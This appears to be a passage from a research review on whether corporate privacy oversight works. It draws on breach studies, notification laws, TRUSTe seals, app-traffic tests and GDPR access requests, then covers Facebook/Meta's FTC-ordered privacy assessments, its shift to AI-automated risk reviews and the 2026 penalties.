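The study's main limitation is that attestation was part of a drive to adopt electronic records. A hospital that attested may have changed its software, training and security at about the same time, and matching it with similar hospitals doesn't show which change mattered. The results also depend on the period studied, since an evaluator who looked only at the short term would have concluded that attestation stopped hackers and made employees careless.

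### Auditors who had a reason to improve

Liu has the best evidence that outside checks can prevent breaches. She studied ordinary audits of financial statements at companies listed on US stock exchanges. Of these companies, 524 had a total of 1,214 breaches. Auditors have to test who can access the systems that produce the accounts. Companies often keep customers' data on connected systems, so an auditor who finds a weakness in one system may alert the company to a weakness in another.

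Companies with good auditors tend to differ from other companies in many ways, so Liu looked for improvements in auditing that the companies hadn't chosen. One came from inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which first inspected different US audit firms in different years. Liu could therefore compare clients of firms that had been inspected with clients of firms that hadn't yet been. After a company's auditor was inspected, the company's chance of having a breach in a given year was 0.4 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 20%.

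The other improvement came when an auditor could learn from a breach at one of its clients. The auditor's clients in other states then became 0.7 percentage points less likely to have a breach, a reduction of about 40%. Liu excluded clients in the same state from this test because they might have learned about the breach directly. The effect took at least two years to appear.

The inspection result is the weaker of the two. It was statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it came mainly from small audit firms because the breach data start in 2005, after inspections had begun. Clients' breaches also started to fall the year before the inspection, so something else may have caused part of the decline. Liu found no such early decline in the test of auditors' learning, though she acknowledges that economic changes within states could have affected that result. Differences in detection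 are less of a concern in both tests, because better auditors should uncover more breaches, and Liu found fewer.

A company pays its auditor, just as it usually pays the outside assessor of its privacy program. Liu's first test suggests that checkers paid in this way do better work when a public body inspects them. Her second test suggests that who receives the findings also matters. The reduction was larger at companies whose boards had a committee for risk, security or technology, or a relatively large number of audit committee members. In the inspection test, this difference was too small to rule out chance.

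### Breach notification laws

California's 2003 breach notification law was the first in the US, and every other state had one by 2018. If the publicity strengthened privacy officers, as Bamberger and Mulligan thought, and companies then protected data better, breaches should have become less common.

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found that the laws did not significantly reduce the number of breaches or exposed records, even where people could sue companies for late notification. They used Privacy Rights Clearinghouse data from 2005 to 2019, with one observation per year for each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, or 765 in total. They compared how breaches changed in states that passed a law with how they changed elsewhere. Identity theft declined in the early years, but not over the whole period.

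These results are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect, although Vaaler and Greenwood call them "precisely estimated nulls". They estimate that the number of breaches fell by about 4%, but under the usual reading of their model, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 21%. That range includes an effect as large as the one Liu found for inspections. The estimate for exposed records is far less certain. They treated any change smaller than 36% of a standard deviation as negligible, and by that test even an 80% fall in exposed records would be negligible.

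Their comparison may also hide a real effect, because a notification law normally protects a state's residents wherever the company is based. Alabama passed its law in 2018, but an Alabama company with customers in California had been subject to California's law since 2003. Such a company may have improved its security long before 2018, which would make Alabama a poor example of a state without a law.

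The Clearinghouse's list also grew as more states began to publish the reports they received. If a new law made breaches less common while publication made them easier to find, the two effects could cancel out. Vaaler and Greenwood considered this unlikely. They repeated the analysis without the breaches that came from state attorneys general, and separately for health data, which came largely from a federal source. They still found no effect. These checks address the growth of the list, but not the problem of companies that operate in many states.

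The study is therefore good evidence that notification laws did not cause a dramatic fall in breaches, but weaker evidence against a moderate benefit. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) quotes the researcher Telang's earlier view that "little empirical evidence supports or disputes" the laws' effectiveness, which is still a fair description.

### No test of privacy officers

No study appears to isolate the effect of appointing a DPO or CPO on breaches or any other measured outcome. This is a large gap, given how many organisations have a DPO. The systematic review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) includes research on DPOs' experience of compliance, but that research consists of four interviews at large Swiss organisations.

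The CNIL's work on the economic benefits of data protection officers (DPOs) comes closest to testing whether they prevent breaches. Some of the French DPOs surveyed said that their role helped to prevent them. One reported that after training on fraudulent emails, the share of employees who clicked on suspicious links fell from 21% to 5%, but the company might have run the same training without a DPO. The CNIL relied on DPOs' perceptions and had no comparison group of companies without a DPO.

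Research on other executives shows why a simple comparison would mislead. A summary by the consultancy Istari, *The Impact of CIO Characteristics on Data Breaches*, reports that companies that publicly disclose having a chief information officer are more likely to have a breach. These companies may well be larger and hold more data, which could explain the difference. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* links chief executives with IT expertise to fewer reported breaches, but companies that choose such chief executives may already care more about security.

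Studies of the GDPR as a whole don't isolate the effect of DPOs either. Frailey (2024), in *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data*, measured the stolen data available in illicit markets instead of relying on companies' own reports, and attributes a 60% reduction to the GDPR. Another study, reported by Power Systems Design, found about ten fewer breaches a year among companies exposed to the law. Both may be right about the law's overall effect, but the GDPR introduced larger fines, DPIAs and compulsory DPOs on the same day. Companies may also have had less data to steal because they deleted what they no longer needed.

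Germany's 20-person threshold for appointing a DPO offers a better test. Researchers could compare companies just below it with companies just above it, which should otherwise be similar. If parliament abolishes this requirement, they could also follow the companies that then drop their DPO. Both studies would need a better measure than reported breaches, because a company without a DPO may have nobody who recognises a breach or knows that it must report one. Its reported breaches could therefore fall even if its data protection gets worse.

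## Outside tests of what companies claim

Breach counts depend on what an organisation notices and discloses, and surveys depend on what people are willing to say. Some researchers and campaigners have instead tested companies' conduct from outside. They gave websites an email address and counted the junk mail, watched where apps sent data, or asked companies for a copy of the data they held. Companies often behaved worse than their own statements suggested, but some tests covered companies already under suspicion.

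### Privacy seals and the sites that displayed them

In the late 1990s, American websites began to display privacy seals to show visitors that an outside organisation had approved how the sites handled personal data. TRUSTe issued the best-known seal. Reputable companies had helped found it because they preferred private certification to regulation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC endorsed the idea in 1999.

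In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman (not the sociologist Lauren Edelman) tested whether websites deserved their trust seals. He examined about half a million popular sites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

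| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the rival BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The gap remained when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

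### How a seal can attract the wrong sites

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which happens when people can't tell good sellers from bad ones and an offer attracts a disproportionate number of the bad ones. Suppose two online shops are considering a seal. One is honest and well known, so the seal would bring it few extra customers. The other sells its visitors' email addresses to spammers, so it would gain more from a seal that persuades visitors to fill in a form. A strict certifier would find out about the spam and refuse. But TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' self-assessments, so the dishonest shop could get the seal about as easily as the honest one.

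By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a visitor's trust in a site only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

If visitors had known this, the seal would have become worthless and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests the seal survived because some visitors learn slowly or not at all, so the early members' good reputation helped the later ones. None of the 61 sites certified in July 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. He had to judge the earlier members by their later conduct, so the trend shows how the membership changed, not whether individual sites got worse.

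TRUSTe also had little financial reason to be strict. Sites paid it up to $7,999 a year, and it earned nothing from an applicant it rejected. According to Edelman, TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

### TRUSTe's reply and the FTC's case

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to change their policies, practices or websites before they were certified. It also said that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public removal of Gratis Internet, and objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy.

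The last objection is partly valid. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so Edelman's test can't establish that TRUSTe misapplied its own standard. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. Still, visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and by that measure it misled them. TRUSTe's figures don't contradict this, since a certifier can make every applicant rewrite its privacy policy and still approve a site that sends people large amounts of junk mail.

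Edelman had also named four certified sites with bad practices. TRUSTe answered that two had left the program, that it had listed the third by mistake, and that the fourth would have to submit its tracking software for a new review. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman pointed out that one of the two sites that left had held its seal for at least 13 months and the other for at least eight. In a comment below TRUSTe's reply, Carolyn Hodge acknowledged on its behalf that some companies were no longer in the program because Edelman had pointed them out. Edelman, an outsider using automated tests, had noticed problems that TRUSTe had missed or tolerated.

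In November 2014 the FTC announced a case against TRUSTe that rested on factual claims about its practices, not on a definition of trustworthy. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. The FTC alleged that it had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each alleged missed check. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. The order also required TRUSTe to report in more detail on its certification work under the US children's privacy law and to keep records of that work for ten years.

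When TRUSTe failed to recheck a site, the site's seal was misleading because it indicated a review that had not happened, even though the site may have behaved well. Companies under FTC orders usually pay their outside assessors too, so those assessors can have the same conflict of interest.

### A stricter seal that stayed small

The Better Business Bureau, a network of local business associations, issued the rival BBBOnLine seal. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Edelman reports that people in the industry credited this detailed evaluation for the seal's better results.

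The difference is plausible, but it rests on very few sites. If BBBOnLine's 287 sites had been no better than the rest, about seven would have been untrustworthy instead of three, and chance could account for a gap of four. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, Edelman's published estimate for the seal is even negative, though too uncertain to mean much. His data do support the claim that BBBOnLine avoided the clear adverse selection that TRUSTe suffered.

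Strict checking was also slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the program to new applicants. The Better Business Bureau's separate reliability seal, which involved less scrutiny, had about 50,000 members, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal's members. A certifier that depends on fees has to choose between examining a few companies well and many superficially, unless someone makes companies pay for the better examination.

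### What apps disclose and what they send

Researchers can also compare a company's conduct with its own privacy policy, which avoids the argument over whose standard to apply. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, which had let companies in Europe send personal data to certified American firms. Companies that relied on it had to stop the transfers or find another legal basis, such as contract terms approved by the European Commission. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* (Zac, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) examined how the developers of more than 2,500 apps in the Spanish Google Play store responded.

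*Automating the GDPR Compliance Assessment for Cross-border Personal Data Transfers* (2021) explains how such a test works. Software reads an app's privacy policy and extracts what the company discloses about sending data abroad. The researchers then run the app and record which personal data leave the phone, who receives them and which country the receiving servers are in. The software compares the disclosures with the recorded transfers and flags possible violations.

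Zac and colleagues found that the apps' actual data transfers did not match their stated policies. They estimate that traditional methods of legal research, which often rely on what companies report about themselves, may miss over 70% of privacy violations. This is a share of violations, not of apps, so if the apps committed ten violations, a researcher using these methods might find fewer than three.

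Self-reports miss so much partly because a company's policy won't mention a transfer that the company is hiding or doesn't know about. Suppose the maker of a running app promises to keep users' routes in Europe, but a third-party map component sends them to a server in the United States. A lawyer who reads the policy will find nothing wrong, and the app's data protection officer (DPO) may not either if the developers never mentioned the component. Surveys of DPOs can therefore understate violations even when every DPO answers honestly.

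Watching an app's traffic can also miscount violations. Researchers may count a transfer to an American server as a violation when a contract they can't see makes it lawful. They may also miss violations, because a company can forward data from its European servers to anyone, and that transfer won't show up in the phone's traffic.

Apps that adopt a recognised compliance tool can still share data without consent. *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* tested Android apps that use the advertising industry's standard system for recording consent. Of these apps, 66.2% shared Google's advertising ID, a code that identifies the user's device to advertisers, without consent. In a separate stage of the test, 55.3% shared it before the user had touched the consent banner. This is close to a textbook case of symbolic compliance, because the apps showed a banner but shared the data anyway. Other apps lack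 even a visible privacy control. In *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android*, Zimmeck, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) checked 100 popular apps for a setting that lets Californians use their legal right to opt out of having their data shared for advertising, and found one in only 48.

### Asking companies for one's own data

The GDPR requires companies to give people a copy of the data held about them on request, which is one of the few duties that an ordinary person can test. *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, reports that only 16.5% of the 121 requests it reviewed received a satisfactory reply, while 53.7% received an incomplete one and almost 30% received none. TikTok, AliExpress and WeChat still had not answered fully after several follow-up requests.

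noyb started with every request made in connection with its own cases since 2018, then kept no more than two per company. People rarely take legal action over a complete reply, so this sample overrepresents bad replies. noyb itself judged which replies were satisfactory, and it published the results to oppose an EU plan to restrict the right of access. It notes, however, that people without lawyers would probably do worse. The 83.5% is best read as a failure rate among companies that noyb had some reason to pursue, many of them large technology companies that could afford to do better.

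A test of 43 news services that recommend articles to readers gave a less extreme result. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that a researcher asked each service to explain its recommendations. Within 19 days, 42% had sent a non-automated answer. Another 28% took 30 to 59 days, although the law normally allows one month, and after two months 21% had sent only an automated answer or none.

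DPOs, by contrast, believe that users' rights are among the duties companies observe best. In noyb's *GDPR Omnibus* (2026), more than 70% of the professionals surveyed also said that the right of access created only some, little or no work. Regulators are also fairly positive. EDPB (2025) reports that 1,185 organisations answered a questionnaire on the right of access, and that about two thirds of the participating authorities then rated compliance as average to high.

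Part of this contrast comes from the samples, since most companies rarely receive a request, while noyb's cases often involve companies that receive many. But DPOs and regulators may also be judging the procedure rather than the replies. A DPO can accurately report that the company has a form, a deadline and a person in charge. It is harder to tell whether a reply left out half the data, because even the person who asked usually doesn't know what the company holds.

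### Where conduct did improve

Outside tests have also found improvements since the GDPR took effect. Li and colleagues reviewed research published up to March 2022, including a study of cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor. The study found that after the GDPR, 49% of the 1,000 most popular websites and 26% of the top 100,000 refrained from placing cookies on EU visitors' devices without consent. American visitors benefited too, though less. Johnson (2022), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, also concludes that companies collected less data after the GDPR. Websites used fewer outside technology vendors as well, but only temporarily.

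Progress on consent was more superficial, as many companies apparently added a consent notice without giving visitors a fair choice. Li and colleagues cite a study of 6,579 popular websites in which 62.1% of the European sites displayed a notice, more than before the GDPR. In another study of popular British websites that used one of the five leading consent tools, only 11.8% met the law's minimum requirements, and about half had no button to reject everything.

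Researchers know much less about the parts of a privacy program that outsiders can't observe. Li and colleagues found that most studies relied on self-reports or publicly available web data, and that very few examined impact assessments.

### Whether privacy programs narrow the gap

The gap between what companies report and what they do might be even wider without privacy programs. These tests can't establish whether this is true, because they mostly compare companies' claims with their conduct rather than comparing companies that have strong programs with similar companies that don't.

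Some evidence suggests that programs help. In one study in Li and colleagues' review, researchers sent requests to 34 providers of internet-connected devices and found that large companies responded faster and more professionally than start-ups because they had departments for security and data protection. Large companies also have more money and practice, so the departments may explain only part of the difference. The Irish regulator, the DPC, sent a questionnaire on access requests to 30 organisations and found the highest compliance among those with established procedures and compliance teams. That result may partly reflect compliance teams' skill at answering such questionnaires.

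Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem either. As with the American breach notification laws, companies based outside the GDPR's territory may have changed their conduct too. Johnson points out that the GDPR covered 31 countries at once and binds foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and that some international companies extended their GDPR measures to all their customers.

Researchers could test this more directly by sending the same access request to similar companies with and without a DPO, or by recording the traffic of their apps. They would have to compare what the companies do instead of how far they fall short of their promises, because a good DPO may persuade a company to promise more. For example, a running app whose policy allows it to send routes anywhere breaks no promise wherever it sends them, yet its users may be worse off than those of an app that promises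 to keep routes in Europe and occasionally fails.

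## Meta and Twitter under privacy orders

Outside tests rarely reveal what a company's privacy staff were doing while its products failed to protect privacy as promised. Much of this is public for Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. Facebook has run a privacy program under a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order since 2012, and lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests have uncovered parts of what its outside assessors wrote. It is probably the best-documented corporate privacy program. Twitter's program is less documented, but former employees have testified about what happened to it after a new owner took over.

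### Three clean reports

In 2012 the FTC alleged that Facebook had told users they could limit who saw their information, but still shared it with the developers of outside apps. Facebook denied wrongdoing but accepted a consent order. According to the FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, the consent order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices. It also required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing data beyond what their privacy settings allowed, and to run a comprehensive privacy program that an outside firm would assess.

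Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy program, the Daily Herald reported. PwC did so in 2013, 2015 and 2017, and each time found that the program's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance of privacy.

The last of these reports covered the two years to February 2017. In December 2015, Facebook learned from a newspaper that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, held data collected through a personality quiz on Facebook. A few hundred thousand people had installed the quiz, but Facebook had also let apps collect data about users' friends, so the data covered up to 87 million people. PwC gave the program a clean report for the whole period, even though Facebook had known about the leak for its last fourteen months. Either PwC hadn't heard about the leak, or it didn't think the leak affected its conclusion.

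The public learned the scale of the leak in March 2018. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, then obtained a redacted copy of PwC's latest report (EPIC, 2018).

### How an assessment works

When the FTC announced the Facebook and Google orders, its officials talked about audits. David Vladeck, who ran its consumer protection bureau, said that auditors would make sure the companies kept the promises in their privacy policies. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains why the assessments did much less than this. Facebook and Google chose a type of review called an attestation, in which an accountant gives an opinion on claims made by the company's managers. It works roughly like this:

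1. Managers write a set of assertions about what the privacy program does. Facebook (2015) told the FTC that its program had nine.
2. Managers list the controls, meaning the procedures that are supposed to make the assertions true. Facebook had 61.
3. The assessor looks for evidence that the controls exist and operate as described, and then gives an opinion on the program.

The company therefore helps set the criteria for its own assessment. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar and the certifier confirms only that the athlete cleared it. In another expert's example, an assessor checks whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set up an account with a weak one.

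Assessors can also rely on thin evidence. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), the accounting profession's standards required only a "reasonable basis" for the assessor's conclusions, and in practice a written policy often counted as evidence. One of the seven points in Google's assessment was that Google had employees working on the privacy program. PwC gave Google a clean report in 2012, the same year the FTC took action against Google for bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. The FTC had learned about the bypass from the *Wall Street Journal*.

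PwC may well have been right that Facebook's 61 controls all operated as its managers described. But managers can only write assertions about risks they have thought of. Gray notes that the FTC's privacy cases usually concern something the company overlooked or failed to disclose properly, and an assessor who starts from the managers' list will rarely find it. Hoofnagle adds in *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments* that many policymakers mistake the assessments for formal audits, which lets both the FTC and the companies present them as more than they are.

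Some of Facebook's business was also outside the assessment. In June 2015, the FTC asked how PwC had treated companies Facebook had bought. PwC answered that it had excluded affiliates that still operated independently, although it did test any Facebook controls they used. The published letters don't name these affiliates, but WhatsApp, which Facebook had bought in October 2014 and was then running largely separately, was probably one.

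### A warning and a new control

PwC did find one relevant problem. Facebook had given makers of phones and other devices, including Apple, Amazon, BlackBerry, Microsoft and Samsung, special access to profile data so their products could offer Facebook features. In 2013 PwC found only "limited evidence" that Facebook was checking how these companies used the data, and warned that weak monitoring would make badly implemented privacy settings harder to detect. TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data* notes that this finding was missing from the version of the report the FTC released in 2018.

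According to MLex, Facebook then replaced the control that PwC had criticised. Instead of getting device makers to show that they complied with its rules, Facebook required them to agree to its data use policy. PwC tested the new control in its next two assessments and found no exceptions.

Facebook argued that the access was lawful anyway, because the order had an exception for service providers. But its response to the warning is hard to defend. PwC had reported a problem to people with power at both Facebook and the FTC. Facebook then changed the control, which became easier to pass because it no longer depended on what the device makers did with the data.

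The FTC didn't do much better. It had PwC's warning from 2013, but opened its investigation of Facebook only in 2018, after the press reported on Cambridge Analytica. This delay is better evidence than the similar-looking bills Waldman cites for the last stage of legal endogeneity, in which regulators defer to companies' own structures. But the FTC didn't defer completely, since its questions about acquisitions show that its staff were reading the reports.

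### What a clean report is worth

An invented example shows how little a clean report can tell an outsider. Suppose that half of all privacy programs are sound, that 95% of sound programs get a clean report, and that 80% of unsound programs get one too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a program with a clean report is sound is

P(sound | clean) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54

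The report raises a 50% probability to only 54%. That increase hardly justifies a large accounting firm's fee, though it is slightly better than the effect of TRUSTe's seal, which should have lowered a visitor's trust.

Three clean reports in a row would raise the figure to about 63% if they were independent. Facebook's reports were not, because the same firm tested a similar list of controls each time and would tend to miss the same things. The figure for a company in Facebook's position would therefore be between 54% and 63%.

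A critical report is much more informative. Only 5% of sound programs get one, compared with 20% of unsound ones, so the chance that the program is sound falls from 50% to 20%. The value of a clean report depends mainly on how often the assessor criticizes unsound programs. If only 20% of unsound programs got a clean report, a clean report would raise the chance that the program is sound from 50% to 83%. Nobody has measured the real rates for FTC assessments. To measure them, researchers would need an independent way to judge the programs, such as the technical tests that Zac and colleagues ran on apps.

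### PwC reaches the opposite view

PwC's next report covered February 2017 to February 2019. PwC sent it to Facebook on 6 June 2019, about seven weeks before the FTC announced a new settlement. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC wrote that it could not complete the assessment, but that if it had, it would have concluded that Facebook's controls were not sufficiently effective. Facebook had not properly authorised the developers who built on its platform or vetted its own new products and features. It had also mismanaged employees' privacy training and had no appropriate procedure for handling incidents such as outsiders misusing data.

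It is more plausible that PwC looked harder or applied a stricter standard than that Facebook's program deteriorated after 2017. PwC's criticism was partly about how Facebook had designed its controls, and it seems unlikely that Facebook had a good procedure for such incidents while it was dealing with the Cambridge Analytica leak and then replaced it with a worse one. PwC also had reason to be stricter, because privacy groups had attacked its 2017 report, Congress had questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and PwC knew that the FTC was examining the same program and might expose anything PwC missed.

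If so, the case supports Bamberger and Mulligan's view that internal checks get much of their force from outside pressure, and PwC found the main weaknesses only after journalists had widely publicized them.

### The second order

The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading users about how much control they had over their data and what data it gave to outside developers, and by failing to run a reasonable privacy program. According to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, one allegation was that Facebook had been more lenient with developers who broke its privacy rules if their apps earned it a lot of money. This is particularly relevant to internal oversight because somebody at Facebook had presumably noticed the violations in those cases, and managers then treated the response as a commercial decision.

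Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, a record for a privacy case. The penalty equaled just under four weeks of revenue at the time, when the company was taking in $16.9 billion a quarter. It also accepted a new order, which took effect in April 2020 and corrected several weaknesses of the old one.

| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | Facebook had to address privacy risks in its products. | Facebook must review every new or modified product before launch and document what it decides about the risks. |
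| Assessor's evidence | The assessor could rely on managers' assertions. | The assessor must rely mainly on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing. |
| FTC's power over the assessor | The FTC could approve Facebook's choice. | The FTC can also remove the assessor. |
| Board | The order gave it no special role. | An independent privacy committee oversees the program and hears directly from the assessor. |
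| Chief executive | The order gave him no personal duty. | He must certify compliance every quarter. |
| Incidents | Facebook had no general duty to report them to the FTC. | Facebook must report those that compromise the data of 500 or more users. |

The FTC (2019) warned that anyone who signs a false certification could face civil and criminal penalties. This gives a chief executive who might otherwise ignore the privacy office a personal reason to ask it questions.

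Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it would neither fix the underlying problems nor deter new violations. Other critics complained that it created a paper trail without changing Facebook's business model. Most of the new duties were indeed procedural, but Facebook had failed partly because of bad procedures, and an assessor required to run tests could have found problems that PwC's method was likely to miss.

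### Protiviti's findings

Facebook selected the consulting firm Protiviti as its new assessor, and the FTC's staff and the Justice Department approved the choice. Protiviti's 230-page first report covers the six months to April 2021. In the report's summary, described in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021), Protiviti thought the program had a logical structure and its main foundations in place. But it also found "gaps and weaknesses" and concluded that Facebook needed to do substantial additional work.

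Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) that the agreement with the FTC had already improved virtually every aspect of Facebook's approach to privacy. He told the FTC that Facebook was strengthening his department so that it could work as an independent compliance function. Protti reported to the chief technology officer, who reported to Zuckerberg, whereas a European data protection officer (DPO) must report directly to top management. A privacy chief who reports to the executive in charge of technology may find it awkward to block that executive's projects.

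Protiviti said it did not rely on managers' assertions. It may have found more than PwC did in its first three reports because the order required it to check for itself. But the program was only six months old, and almost any new program of that size would have gaps, so the comparison can't show how much the stricter rules contributed.

Outsiders can't judge how serious the gaps were, because Facebook and the FTC redacted them before releasing the report to the news service MLex. They even removed how many documents Protiviti had read and how many people it had interviewed (Swift, 2021, *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*). They also blacked out the description of Protiviti's test of whether outside apps could get more data than Facebook's rules allowed, which was the weakness behind the Cambridge Analytica leak. Meta said that the redactions protected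 confidential commercial information and that the FTC had decided on them with input from Meta and Protiviti.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of a company's weaknesses would help attackers. The number of interviews is much less likely to help them, and without such details a reader can't tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. Outside evaluators of AI developers depend on the same kind of permission to publish.

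### The FTC's attempt to go further

In May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the 2020 order. Relying mainly on Protiviti's report, it said the most serious deficiencies and the number of gaps together posed substantial risks to the public. It considered the problems with outside apps particularly significant because its previous case had involved the same areas.

The FTC's most radical proposal was to stop Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. It also wanted to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. The assessor's findings had previously had no direct effect on launches. Under the ban on releases, a single critical finding could have cost Meta billions of dollars, which would have put the assessor under enormous pressure.

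The FTC also alleged two specific failures:

- Facebook had promised in April 2018 to cut off an app's access to a user's data if the user hadn't opened the app for 90 days. In some cases it went on sharing the data until June 2020.
- Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13, was supposed to let them talk only to contacts their parents had approved. Coding errors let some children into group chats and video calls with other people at various times between June 2018 and July 2019.

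A review of documents would miss both problems, because in each case Facebook had a rule and its software didn't follow it. But both failures ended before October 2020, when the new program had to be in place, so they are evidence about the old program. Protiviti's findings are the only part of the FTC's case that directly concerns the new program.

Meta (2024) replied that it had complied with the order, that it had disclosed the coding errors itself, and that the FTC was wrong to treat gaps in a program as proof that the program didn't work. It also argued that misusing the assessment this way would harm the FTC's future efforts. This argument is sound, though Meta had an obvious interest in making it. Any good assessor will find gaps in a large program. If a regulator treats every gap as a violation, companies will prefer assessors who find few of them, and their employees will be less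 candid in interviews. A regulator can avoid this by punishing companies for leaving known gaps open rather than for having gaps. Because the findings are redacted, outsiders can't tell whether the FTC was faulting Meta for having gaps or for leaving known ones open.

More than five years after Protiviti reported the gaps, nobody has ruled on whether they broke the 2020 order. In May 2025 a federal appeals court held that the order's terms were effectively part of a court order, so the FTC could ask a court to enforce them but could not change them itself (Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*). Meta then got a judge to pause its separate constitutional challenge to the FTC, according to the timeline in Law360's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission et al*. The two sides were still arguing about jurisdiction on 12 November 2026, when Meta's lawyer told a judge that the judge's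 court alone had authority over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

### Automated reviews

In 2025 Meta began to change the product reviews themselves. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human risk assessors had to approve an update before a product team could release it to billions of users. Under the new process, a team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team must verify that it has met these requirements before launch. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but the product team usually decides whether to ask for a human review.

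Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it audits those decisions, and that it still used human expertise for novel and complex issues. The documents Allyn and Bond saw suggest a broader plan, since Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. In October 2025, Meta told employees in its risk organisation that it was cutting jobs there because automation had replaced much of the manual work.

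Automating some reviews makes sense because the 2020 order requires a review of every new or modified product, and a company of Meta's size makes a huge number of small changes. Time that reviewers spend on trivial changes, such as a new button colour, is time they can't spend on risky ones, such as a feature that exposes children's locations. An automated system may also apply a known rule more consistently than a tired employee.

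The risk is that the system will sort projects wrongly, because its decision depends on the product team's answers. If the running app's team hasn't noticed where the routes begin, it will honestly answer no when asked whether the map reveals where users live. The project then looks low-risk, and the person who might have spotted the problem never reviews it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

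Meta's audits could catch such mistakes if the auditors examine the products as well as the questionnaires. It is too early to conclude that the reviews have become worse, because Meta has not published results such as how often human reviewers overturn an automated approval. But the change removes a step at which someone outside the product team had to agree.

An internal announcement said that Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and data in the EU. European users may therefore keep more human oversight than others, as one would expect if a company keeps its reviewers mainly where the law makes it risky to go without them.

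### Penalties and product rules in 2026

Two cases brought by American states ended in much larger sums than the FTC had obtained. In September 2026 a jury in New Mexico found that Facebook and its leaders had made 26 misleading statements about privacy, hate speech and other subjects. According to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*, some were about Facebook's outside investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so a company can evidently mislead people about its checks as well as its products.

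On 21 October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. In *Facebook's misleading privacy claims land Meta a $25 billion penalty*, Arntz (2026) reports that the jury counted 43,899,725 violations, based on the estimated audience for each statement. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, which would have come to more than $219 billion, but the judge reduced the amount. He found that earlier penalties, including the FTC's $5 billion, had not stopped Meta from misleading people.

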